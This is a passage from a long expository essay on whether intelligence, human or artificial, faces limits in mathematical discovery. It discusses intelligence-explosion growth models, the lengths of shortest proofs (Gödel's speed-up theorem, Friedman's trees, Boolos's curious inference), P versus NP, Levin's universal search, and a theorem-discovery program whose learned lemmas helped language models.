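*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses forecasting as an example, since uncertainty accumulates rapidly as one looks further ahead. In a large forecasting contest, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Differences between people persisted even though the task gets steeply harder. The paper accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that we have no reason to think humans are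 close to them.

The seventh premise fails if there can be a great many AIs. In Branwen's comparison, a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years to train and is one of millions who started, while anyone with a Go program can copy it to another computer. In mathematics, a million copies could work on a million conjectures, or try different approaches to the same one, though they would help less with work that has to be done in sequence.

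### Whether thinking pays for better thinking

Naam and Branwen disagree mostly about what happens when a mind uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment. Cognitive work invested in larger or faster computers, or in better algorithms, makes more cognitive work possible, and he asks whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going.

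Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced through fission. When k was below 1, activity rose a little after each adjustment and then settled. When the team raised k to 1.0006, activity doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky says that minds need not behave like uranium. He uses the example to show that a small difference in returns can separate a process that settles from one that keeps growing.

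He then describes three positions. The "intelligence fizzle" is a more extreme form of Naam's argument. In it, the equivalent of k is below 1, because most searches grow exponentially and each linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. An amount of work w then yields an improvement of only log(w). Putting that improvement back into the effort gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly any better. With w at a million and logarithms to base 2, the initial improvement is 19.93, and putting it back into the effort raises this by about 0.00003.

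In the middle position, the equivalent of k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs would then speed up growth gradually, since each would contribute only a small part of the total.

The third position is that k is well above 1. The argument for it comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability evidently didn't require exponentially more evolution. Humans have also never been able to use the profits of agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky favours this position but admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is incredibly oversimplified, and he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

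The evolutionary evidence counts against the claim that every gain in intelligence must require exponentially more resources than the last. It is weaker evidence about proofs, because our ancestors were not selected for proving theorems and nobody has a scale for comparing their mathematical ability with ours.

Later work has made the question more precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an equation that economists often use, in which A is the capability of an AI, k is now just a constant, and the rate at which A grows is

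kAʳ.

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A goes to infinity in a finite time, so the equation must stop being a good description before then. If r is 0, growth is linear. Naam's quadratic case gives r = 0 when the hardware stays the same, which agrees with the doublings above, each of which took twice as long as the last.

In one model the paper discusses, A is the efficiency with which AIs use their computers, and r is 1 + λ − β. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of computers, growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. Naam's case amounts to λ = 1 and β = 2. The dispute over whether "hard problems" hold intelligence back is therefore partly about the values of λ and β, which people could try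 to measure. According to the paper, however, a model of efficiency leaves out improvements in intelligence itself.

It also argues that the equation omits the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, from one AI to a better one. If each round takes at least a month, there are at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large each is. Growth can go to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky's reactor shows how much such a delay can matter. About 0.6% of the neutrons from each fission came out late, and without them the reactor's activity would have died away. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, activity would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

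Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI agents that now write and edit code on their own. But the loop may still have to wait for things outside a data centre. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay from May 2026, argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only such source is slow, sequential contact with the real world. Mathematics looks like the hardest case for this argument. The theorem-discovery program of Ota and colleagues found its own problems starting from a few axioms, although it stayed within propositional logic.

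### What the sceptics keep

No finite mind will be like Hahn's omniscient one, and the busy beaver numbers give a precise example of the limit. Suppose an algorithm gave infinitely many correct values of BB(n) and never a wrong one. To find BB(10), we could wait until it gave the value for some larger number of states, then run every 10-state machine for that many steps. Any machine still running would never stop, so we would know BB(10). The same method would give every other value, which no algorithm can do. So a reasoner whom an algorithm could imitate, and who is never wrong about these numbers, will state only finitely many of them, however long she lives. A more capable reasoner may state more of them, but still only finitely many.

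It is harder to name a single question that no mind could answer, because the theorems about algorithms concern whole classes of questions. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could solve by any proof. He hoped the first was true. Lucas's argument for the first fails, which leaves the second possible but unproven. There may also be questions whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone in the physical universe to write out.

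The sceptics can also still argue for diminishing returns. Nothing in Branwen's essay shows that improving a mind gets easier as the mind improves, and Naam's quadratic case may be about right. But the theorems don't establish a ceiling near the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. That seems right, but the absence of a ceiling near us is no evidence that any particular mind will far surpass us, or do so soon.

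### The facts on which the dispute turns

Most of the disagreement would go away if people knew the answers to these questions:

- Can human mathematicians do anything that no algorithm could imitate? Lucas and Penrose need this to be so, and Gödel's theorem does not establish it.
- How hard are the statements that mathematicians care about, compared with the hardest statements of the same length?
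- How much can better judgement narrow a search for a proof, and how close do the best human mathematicians already come to the best possible judgement?
- Does each improvement in a reasoning system make the next one cheaper or more expensive, and by how much?
- How short can a round of improvement become before it has to wait for new hardware, experiments or some other step that thinking can't speed up?
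- Do the theorems that people want have proofs short enough for any reasoner to write down? If they don't, even perfect judgement about where to look will not help.

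## How long the shortest proof of a theorem must be

One possible program contains a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and only prints it, which takes about one step per symbol. The centuries mathematicians needed to find a proof don't add to the program's running time. A minimum over all possible reasoners includes those who find the proof by luck, so the fact that somebody had to find the proof first doesn't exclude this program.

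Writing out a proof of any theorem likewise takes at least as many steps as the proof has symbols, and a program with the shortest proof built in needs hardly any more. For a single theorem, the length of the shortest proof is therefore the only minimum that applies to everyone who has to produce a written proof. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, similarly compares the size of a proof with the running time of a computation. The minimum was 24 symbols for II+II=IIII, but for some other short theorems it is more than anyone could ever write.

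### A statement whose proofs are all long

In a 1983 note, Joel Spencer wrote that mathematicians were only beginning to realize that some short, interesting theorems might not have short proofs. Davis (1998) reproduces part of the note in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

Some short theorems must have very long proofs, because no computable function limits the length of proofs. But the argument for this doesn't point to any particular theorem. Gödel's method of letting a statement refer to itself does. Let S be the statement

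S: there is no proof of S in Peano arithmetic with fewer than N symbols.

Take N to be 10¹⁰⁰. Writing that number down takes only 101 digits, so S is short.

To see that S is true, suppose it had a proof with fewer than N symbols. Peano arithmetic can check any particular string, so it would also prove that S has a proof that short, which is the denial of S. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S has no proof with fewer than N symbols, which is what S states.

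S also has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Only finitely many strings have fewer than N symbols, so one could check each of them and show that none is a proof of S. These checks can all be written out in Peano arithmetic, and together they prove S. Gödel's original sentence stated that it had no proof of any length, so checking finitely many strings could not have confirmed it.

Since S is true, each of its proofs in Peano arithmetic has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

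Yet the argument that S is true took one paragraph. It can be carried out in Peano arithmetic except for the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Set theory proves that assumption, so S has a short proof there, whose length grows only as some power of the number of digits in N. Changing N from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ makes the minimum proof length in Peano arithmetic 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, but only about doubles the number of digits in N.

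Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, used Lean to check a theorem that some provable statements have no short proof. They measure a proof by its Gödel number, the number that encodes it, which is roughly 2ⁿ for a proof of n symbols. The theorem lets one choose a very fast-growing function, such as one whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3, and apply it to a number such as a billion. There is then a true statement whose proofs all have Gödel numbers at least as large as the function's value. Saitou and Noguchi suggest that no human could write down or even read such a proof.

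### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel published a short paper comparing the lengths of proofs in a series of increasingly strong systems. The first is Peano arithmetic, the second adds variables for sets of numbers, the third adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel stated that, for each system and any computable function f, some theorem of that system has a proof of k steps in the next system, but every proof of it in the original system takes more than f(k) steps.

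Gödel measured a proof's length in steps, meaning lines, and never gave a proof of his claim. The choice of measure matters because a line can be any length. According to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Andrzej Mostowski proved the theorem for length in symbols in 1952, as did Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971. Rohit Parikh proved it for steps in 1973, and so did Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, but only for languages whose function symbols apply to one number at a time, which excludes + and × as function symbols. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), Samuel Buss gave what he called the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

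He also proved a stronger result. Infinitely many theorems of the weaker system can all be proved in the stronger system within the same fixed number of steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove them all in the weaker system. This couldn't happen if we counted symbols instead of steps, because there are only finitely many proofs with a given number of symbols.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that a system can be strengthened enough by adding any axiom it can't prove, without moving to the next system in Gödel's series. If T is a consistent system with enough arithmetic, and A is a statement that T doesn't prove, then no computable function limits how much adding A shortens the proofs of T's theorems.

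Suppose a computable function limited how much adding A to T as an axiom could shorten proofs. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a short proof for every statement B, because it follows from A alone. If T without the axiom also proves "A or B", its shortest proof would then be within a limit we could calculate, and we could find out whether T proves "A or B" by checking every string up to that limit. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T plus the denial of A proves B, so we would have an algorithm for recognising the theorems of T plus the denial of A. That system is consistent, since T doesn't prove A, and no consistent system with this much arithmetic has such an algorithm. Therefore no computable function limits the shortening. Saitou and Noguchi have checked this theorem in Lean too.

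### Stating that a system has no short contradiction

The second incompleteness theorem prevents Peano arithmetic from proving its own consistency. But for each n, it can prove Con(n), the statement that no proof of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer. One way is to check all the candidate proofs, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that their number is exponential in n.

Harvey Friedman and Pudlak worked out how much better one can do. There are constants ε > 0 and k such that the shortest proof of Con(n) in Peano arithmetic has

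more than n^ε symbols and, for large n, at most n^k.

The lower bound comes from a statement like S, which has no short proof. Peano arithmetic has a short proof that Con(n) implies such a statement when N is a small power of n. A short proof of Con(n) would therefore give a short proof of that statement, which is impossible.

The upper bound comes from using a general argument instead of checking every string. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its statements at once, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed complexity. It can then prove that the axioms up to that complexity are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. No proof within the limit can end in 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 is not true. The same method yields a proof of S whose length is some power of N, which is enormous but far shorter than a record of checking every string.

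For some ways of setting up the rules, Pudlak narrowed the range further, to between about n/(log n)² and n. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, that is between roughly 10⁹⁵ and 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, ignoring constant factors. A system that proves Peano arithmetic consistent can prove the same statement much more briefly. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that such a system can prove the general statement once and substitute n, so the proof's length grows only with the number of digits in n (333 in binary for n = 10¹⁰⁰).

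The lower bound also gives a roundabout proof of the second incompleteness theorem. If Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it too could prove Con(n) by substituting n, and for large n these proofs would be shorter than the lower bound.

Pudlak says these are not real mathematical theorems that would interest an ordinary mathematician, though they interest people who study foundations. Two other examples come closer to ordinary mathematics.

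### Friedman's trees

A rooted tree is a set of points that branch out from a single root. Suppose each point carries one of k labels. One tree embeds into another if we can match its points with points of the other so that the labels agree and branches still meet in the corresponding places. Joseph Kruskal proved that in any infinite sequence of such finite trees, some tree embeds into a later one.

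Friedman (1998) describes a finite version in *length of proofs*. The i-th tree in a sequence may have at most i points. For each k, there is a length n such that every sequence of n trees with k labels contains a tree that embeds into a later one. With one label, n = 2 is enough, because a single point embeds into any tree. With two labels, n = 4 is enough. If the first tree is a point labelled 1, every later tree must use only the label 2 to avoid an embedding. The second tree can be two joined points and the third a single point, but the third then embeds into any such fourth tree.

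With six labels, the statement that some n is enough takes only a few lines to write out in full. Friedman proved that in a system called ID₁, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic, every proof of it has at least

2^(2^(2^…))

symbols, with a thousand twos in the stack. A stack of five already has 19,729 digits. ID₁ does prove the statement, because one could take a large enough n and check every sequence, but Friedman says that the smallest such n is far larger even than the stack of a thousand. In the next system, ID₂, the statement has a short proof.

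Friedman says that a less awkward way of writing proofs, with more abbreviations, might reduce the height of the stack only to 998 or so. He never published a streamlined account of this work and refers readers to a 1984 write-up by R. L. Smith.

ID₁ is also much weaker than the set theory mathematicians normally use. Friedman thinks it "morally certain" that some statements have short proofs from large cardinal axioms but no proof in ZFC with fewer symbols than the same stack. He had not proved this when he wrote it.

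### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos found a small puzzle with the same property. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises. Three describe a function f on the positive whole numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two premises state that 1 has a property D and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

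By the last two premises, D holds for each positive whole number in turn, so this looks trivial. But the obvious first-order proof goes up to f(5, 5) one number at a time, and f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, so f(3, 4) = 65,536. By the third equation, f(4, 3) is also 65,536, and f(4, 4) = f(3, 65,536), which is a stack of 65,536 twos.

Boolos described a valid inference whose every derivation in a standard system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. He wrote that it is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device to write such a derivation down. The number f(4, 4) is a stack of 2s, each the exponent of the one below. Ketland quotes Boolos as saying the stack is 65,536 high, which agrees with the equations defining f. *Some more curious inferences* prints 64,536, evidently a slip.

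In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all collections of objects, there is a proof that fits on a few pages. Let C be the smallest collection that contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. The proof shows that if x and y are in C, then f(x, y) is too. Since 5 is in C, so is f(5, 5), which the proof never calculates. Property D also holds for 1, and for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, so everything in C has D, including f(5, 5).

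Ketland split this argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle quickly verified each one. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) got Isabelle to automate the proof after people had supplied one or two definitions. According to *A Lost Proof*, replacing 5 with larger numbers makes the first-order proofs grow beyond any limit, while the higher-order proof stays short.

The difference in length comes from the principle that collections such as C exist. Set theory is usually written in first-order logic, but it can prove the result briefly because its axioms imply that these collections exist. In both Boolos's example and Friedman's, the short proof needs stronger principles for defining sets.

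### What lemmas save

Lemmas can shorten proofs without new axioms. Suppose we want to show from Boolos's last two premises that 1,025 has property D. The direct proof uses the step from x to x + 1 a total of 1,024 times.

Instead, we can use the step twice to prove a lemma: if x has D, so does x + 2. Using that lemma twice proves that if x has D, so does x + 4. The tenth lemma of this kind covers x + 1,024, and using it once takes us from 1 to 1,025, for 21 uses in total. Reaching 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 takes 201 uses, while the direct proof takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

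Lemmas about more complicated properties shorten proofs much more. Pudlak gives a sequence of theorems about towers of exponents made of twos, such as 2^(2^2). With lemmas, the size of the proof of the nth theorem grows only as a power of n. Without lemmas, the proof needs at least as many lines as the value of a tower about n twos high.

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that every theorem of first-order logic can be proved without lemmas. In his system, lemmas enter a proof through a single rule, called cut, and he showed how to turn any proof that uses cut into one that doesn't. Every formula in the new proof is part of the theorem, except that its variables may be replaced by particular terms. A person who looked only for proofs of this kind would never have to think of a concept that the theorem doesn't mention, but for some theorems she would have to write out a number of steps given by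 a tall stack of twos, each the exponent of the one below it.

*Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) shows that if one draws arrows to trace how a formula's influence spreads through a short proof about a very large number, some of the arrows must form loops. Removing the loops lengthens the proof by more than any fixed number of nested exponentials can bound. Even reusing lines can make a proof much shorter. If a proof uses each line twice to derive the next, proving a line again for each use doubles the work at every step.

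### Choosing the axioms

The length of a theorem's shortest proof depends on the proof system, since making the theorem an axiom reduces its proof to one line. So far, this length also does little to explain why famous theorems took so long to prove. Pudlak says that logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. He calls showing that a result such as the four colour theorem has no short proof in set theory a very distant goal. Wiles's proof gives an upper bound for Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has a lower bound that would explain the delay.

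Pudlak also finds the speed-up theorems "rather disturbing" for this project. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in set theory, adding the plausible axiom that set theory is consistent might make a short proof possible, and we would again have no explanation for why nobody could find one.

No single system would give short proofs of everything either. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that for every sound system there is another whose finite consistency statements can be proved in the first, but no computable function bounds the length of those proofs. This result applies to systems whose axioms a program can list. It is not known whether the same holds when a fast algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms.

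A reasoner could keep moving to stronger systems, but she needs a reason to accept their axioms, and shorter proofs alone aren't enough. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument applies even when the added axiom is false. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is presumably false, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, so adding it would shorten the proofs of some theorems of Peano arithmetic by more than any given computable amount. Adding a contradiction would give short proofs of every statement. Gödel counted easier proofs among the consequences that could justify an axiom, but these cases suggest that easier proofs are weak evidence without other support.

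There is better support for S. A proof of S in Peano arithmetic would persuade only someone who trusted Peano arithmetic. Anyone who thinks that its axioms are true and that its rules lead from truths only to truths should also think that it never proves a contradiction. The short proof assumes nothing more, so anyone who would accept the long proof has good reason to accept the short one.

Some stronger systems are also safe because they add no theorems of the kind we care about. Gödel–Bernays set theory deals with classes as well as sets, but it proves the same statements about sets as ZFC. Pudlak mentions it as a typical example of such an extension greatly shortening some proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* connects these shorter proofs with Hilbert's idea that simplifying proofs could justify methods that go beyond the finite.

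Friedman's trees are a harder case. Friedman describes the methods behind the short proof as standard but clearly impredicative, meaning they define a set by referring to a collection that includes the set itself. Some mathematicians have rejected such definitions. Anyone who rejects them and works only in ID₁ would need a proof too long for anyone to write.

A reasoner can't be sure that her axioms are consistent just because nobody has found a contradiction. Pudlak describes a system, of a type that Parikh studied in 1971, with a predicate that we can read as "small". Its extra axioms state that 0 is small, that x + 1 is small whenever x is, and that a tower of 2¹⁰⁰ twos, each the exponent of the one below it, is not small. These axioms contradict one another, since adding 1 to 0 enough times gives the number in the third axiom. But every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone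 to write, even with lemmas.

### A short proof that a long proof exists

Peano arithmetic has a short proof of the statement "S has a proof in Peano arithmetic", although every proof of S itself has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The short proof doesn't assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it has two cases. If S has a proof with fewer than N symbols, then S has a proof. If it doesn't, the record of checking every string with fewer than N symbols is itself a proof of S.

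Peano arithmetic can't briefly derive S from "S has a proof". If it could, combining that derivation with the short proof of "S has a proof" would give a short proof of S, and there isn't one. A person who trusts Peano arithmetic can take this step immediately, because she believes whatever it proves. After reading the short argument, she knows that S is true and has a proof, though she will never see that proof.

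Whether she has discovered S depends on what counts as a discovery. If a discovery requires a written proof in Peano arithmetic, no reasoner in our universe will ever discover S. But this requirement seems too strict in Boolos's case. His second-order proof shows that f(5, 5) has property D whenever the premises hold, so by Gödel's completeness theorem a first-order derivation must exist. It would be odd to call the question open just because nobody can write that derivation down.

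Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not formal either, yet few would deny that he had discovered that the theorem was true. The difference is that his readers expected the formal version of his argument to be short enough for people or computers to write out.

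## How hard it is to find a proof that exists, and what can be known without one

A computer can check a proof of a million symbols in a moment, but someone who has only the statement must first find the proof. That is hard because, in a language with 50 symbols, the number of strings of that length has about 1.7 million digits. The results about very long proofs don't explain this difficulty, because a proof of a million symbols is short enough to write down. How hard the search is depends on how much a method can improve on listing strings.

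### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how long it takes to determine whether a proof of a given length exists (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). It is easy to build a machine that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the most steps the machine takes on any formula for a given n. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

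He wrote that φ(n) must be at least kn for some constant k. If some machine came close to that, or even to kn², he thought the consequences would be of the greatest significance. Although no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is a theorem, machines could then take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, it would be pointless to think about the problem further. If φ(n) were exactly n², a machine that takes a billion steps a second could determine in about 28 hours whether a statement has a proof of ten million symbols.

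Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible. He knew of no better lower bound than kn, and he knew of other finite problems in which a clever method reduces the number of steps from N to about log N or (log N)². One is deciding whether any square number leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p. Trying the squares one by one can take about p/2 steps, but with the law of quadratic reciprocity the number of steps depends only on how many digits p has. For proofs of 100 symbols, N is about 10¹⁷⁰ and log₂ N is only 564.

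Urquhart says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light around 1989 and that its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. Von Neumann had thought along similar lines in a 1949 letter, where he asked about the complexity of Alfred Tarski's procedure for deciding statements of elementary algebra and geometry.

### Why Gödel's question is as hard as any in NP

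P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a feasible algorithm can solve, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a certificate, a reasonably short string that a feasible algorithm can check. The question "does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000,000?" is in NP because the factor itself is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can find the answer doesn't need a certificate. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is in P.

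Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate. The time allowed is a power of n itself, not of the number of digits in n, because reading the proof can take n steps. The problem is also NP-complete, so a feasible algorithm for it would give a feasible algorithm for every problem in NP.

The usual way to show this uses a problem called satisfiability, which is to decide whether a compound statement, such as "exactly one of p and q is true", can be made true by some choice of true and false for its basic parts. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. He treated the run of a program that checks certificates as a table of symbols, with one row for each step. A long compound statement can describe this table, requiring each row to follow from the one above and the last row to record a yes. Some choice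 of true and false satisfies the statement exactly when some certificate passes the check.

It remains to turn satisfiability into a question about proofs. For "exactly one of p and q is true", consider this statement of first-order logic:

If Ann is old and Ben is not, then there are two people of whom exactly one is old.

Making p true and q false corresponds to choosing Ann for x and Ben for y. If some choice of true and false works, the first-order statement has a short proof, which is to choose Ann for each "true" and Ben for each "false" and check the result. If no choice works, as with "p is true and p is not true", the corresponding statement is false whenever Ann is old and Ben is not, so it has no proof. Anyone who could quickly tell whether short proofs exist could therefore quickly solve satisfiability, and with it every other problem in NP.

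### What P = NP would and would not give

If P = NP, there is a feasible algorithm for finding proofs as well as for detecting whether they exist. The algorithm checks whether any proof of at most n symbols begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then the second, and so on until the answer is yes. It then keeps that symbol and does the same for the next place in the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, this takes at most about 50n checks, each of which is a problem in NP.

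A polynomial-time algorithm for finding proofs could still be too slow to use. If it took n¹⁰ steps to search for a proof of up to n symbols, finding a proof of a million symbols could take 10⁶⁰ steps. It also wouldn't help with theorems that have no short proof. Learning that a statement has no proof of up to 10,000,000 symbols wouldn't show that it is unprovable, and provability would remain undecidable in general. Mathematicians would still have to choose their axioms, an exception Gödel acknowledged, and decide which statements are worth proving.

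A proof that P ≠ NP would also settle less than people might expect, since it would be another result about the worst case.

### Long proofs and hard searches

Propositional logic shows how the difficulty of finding a proof differs from the proof's length. Recognising tautologies is in coNP, the class of problems in which every no answer has a certificate. Here the certificate is a single row of the truth table in which the statement is false. The problem is also among the hardest in coNP, as Ota and colleagues note when explaining why their program's task is not trivial.

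A natural certificate for a yes answer would be a proof, but a tautology might have only long ones. In the 1970s Cook and Robert Reckhow made this precise. They counted as a proof system any feasible checking procedure that accepts at least one string as a proof of each tautology and accepts none for any other statement. They then showed that

NP = coNP exactly when some proof system gives every tautology a proof no longer than a fixed power of the tautology's own length.

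If every tautology had a short proof that a feasible algorithm could check, these proofs would serve as certificates, and the set of tautologies would be in NP. Recognizing tautologies is among the hardest problems in coNP, so every other problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate that a feasible algorithm can check, and Cook and Reckhow's broad definition counts these certificates as proofs.

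If NP ≠ coNP, then in every proof system some tautologies have only long proofs, and better searching cannot shorten them. If NP = coNP but P ≠ NP, some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, but no feasible algorithm always finds them. If P = NP, then NP = coNP too, so such a system exists and a feasible algorithm can find the short proofs.

Logicians have proved some lower bounds on proof length for weak systems. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that resolution, a simple system on which many automated provers rely, needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The principle has much shorter proofs in textbook systems, such as the one with three axiom schemes that Ota and colleagues' program uses. Nobody has shown, for any family of tautologies, that proofs in these textbook systems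 must grow faster than every fixed power of the tautologies' length.

No one has yet proved that a fast search for short proofs is impossible, either. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, and that even a machine that always guesses correctly needs at least about n/log n steps. These bounds are far below exponential, and they leave open the possibility that φ(n) grows only as fast as kn², which Gödel thought would change mathematics. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, largely because decades of work on many NP-complete problems have produced no feasible algorithm for any of them. This is the kind of evidence one might have for a law of physics. Aaronson reports that the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper claiming that satisfiability requires exhaustive search. He calls the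 paper nonsense and says that the editor-in-chief declined other experts' requests to retract it.

### Trying every method at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin, who had discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described a search that is, by one measure, almost as good as any other method of finding proofs. It tries every method, so nobody needs to know in advance which is best.

The search goes through rounds numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round k it does the following:

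1. Take every program of at most k bits, and give it the statement to prove.
2. Run each program of l bits for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so that a program one bit longer gets half as many.
3. Check anything that a program prints, and count the checking among that program's steps. If the output is a proof of the statement, stop.

The programs must be in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. This ensures that round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. Now suppose that some program of l bits finds and checks a proof in t steps. Levin's search gives that program enough time once 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t. Adding up all the rounds until then, and ignoring the cost of switching between programs, the search takes at most

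4 × 2ˡ × t

steps. The factor 2ˡ depends on the method and not on the statement. So if there is a feasible method for finding short proofs, Levin's search is feasible too, and anyone could write it today without knowing what the method is.

But that factor makes the search useless in practice. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the method finds a proof in one second, the factor alone stretches that to about 4 × 10²² years. And 100 bits is a very short description, about a dozen letters of ordinary computer text. The search also tries programs that simply contain the proof, but a proof of 100 symbols takes about 565 bits, and 2⁵⁶⁵ is about 10¹⁷⁰, so this is no faster than the machine that lists strings.

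Not knowing which method to use multiplies a searcher's work by this factor. Someone who already has the right 100 bits needs only t steps, as does anyone she teaches. The earlier searcher who could tell which two of ten legal choices were worth trying had an advantage of this kind, but we did not explain where her judgement came from. She might have got it from practice, a teacher or a very lucky guess. If we start timing only when she reads the statement, we leave out any work that went into it.

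Levin's bound can be applied to a trained neural network in two ways. If the program contains the finished network, its length l is enormous, since even a small network has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. If the program contains only the instructions for training the network, l is much smaller, but the running time t includes all the training. Bennett's logical depth involves the same trade-off between program length and running time.

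Levin's bound is an upper bound, so it does not show that finding a good method must take anything like 10³⁰ attempts. Learning can take far fewer if the learner can tell when she is partly right. Suppose the 100 bits come in ten groups of ten, and each correct group lets her solve some problems she could not solve before. She can then find the groups one at a time, in at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 attempts. Practice on easy problems can show her that she is partly right, but with a single hard theorem she may see no sign of progress until the whole proof is complete.

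### A program that learned from its own lemmas

Ota and colleagues' theorem-discovery program learned in stages of this kind. It builds proofs on a stack of formulas, adding new ones at the top. At first, it has four possible actions. Three each add one of the axiom schemes to the stack, and the fourth applies the system's only rule to the top two formulas and replaces them with the result. Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem.

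The program makes 204,800 attempts in each of six generations, with at most seven actions per attempt. For each attempt, it picks a theorem it has already found and tries to prove it again. It often proves a different theorem instead, but it can learn from those attempts too, because the actions are still a correct proof of that theorem.

To choose its lemmas, the program discards any theorem that is a special case of another, then ranks the rest by an estimate of how often it can prove them again,

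(m + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of times it has tried and m the number of times it has succeeded. A theorem that it proved once in eight tries scores 0.2. The lowest scores come first, because a theorem that is hard to prove again saves the most work as a lemma. The program added 20 lemmas after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 38. From then on, it could put any of them on the pile in a single action.

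These lemmas let the program reach much longer proofs. A proof of seven actions puts four formulas on the pile and applies the rule three times. In the second generation, each of the four formulas can be a lemma whose own proof took seven actions, so the whole proof can replace up to 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 of the original actions. By the sixth generation the limit is 8,191. With 20 lemmas there are 24 possible actions and about 4.6 billion sequences of seven actions, most of them illegal. Without lemmas, there are about 4.6 billion billion sequences of 31 actions. But only some long proofs can be shortened this much.

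The growing number of theorems doesn't show how much reusing lemmas helped, because Ota and colleagues did not run the same program for six generations without its lemmas. By the end, the program had proved nine of 30 problems inspired by Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook.

The better evidence comes from giving the lemmas to other systems. Without them, OpenAI's language model GPT-5, at its highest setting, solved about 23% of the 30 problems in this formal system. Its success rate and that of the older model GPT-4o both rose when the researchers put the 38 lemmas in their instructions. One problem that GPT-5 could solve only with the lemmas was to prove "if A, then if not A, B". Its proof used two of them. One, "if not A, then if A, B", is obviously similar to the goal. The other is a cumbersome formula with four variables that does not appear among the textbook problems, and its use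 is hard to see at a glance.

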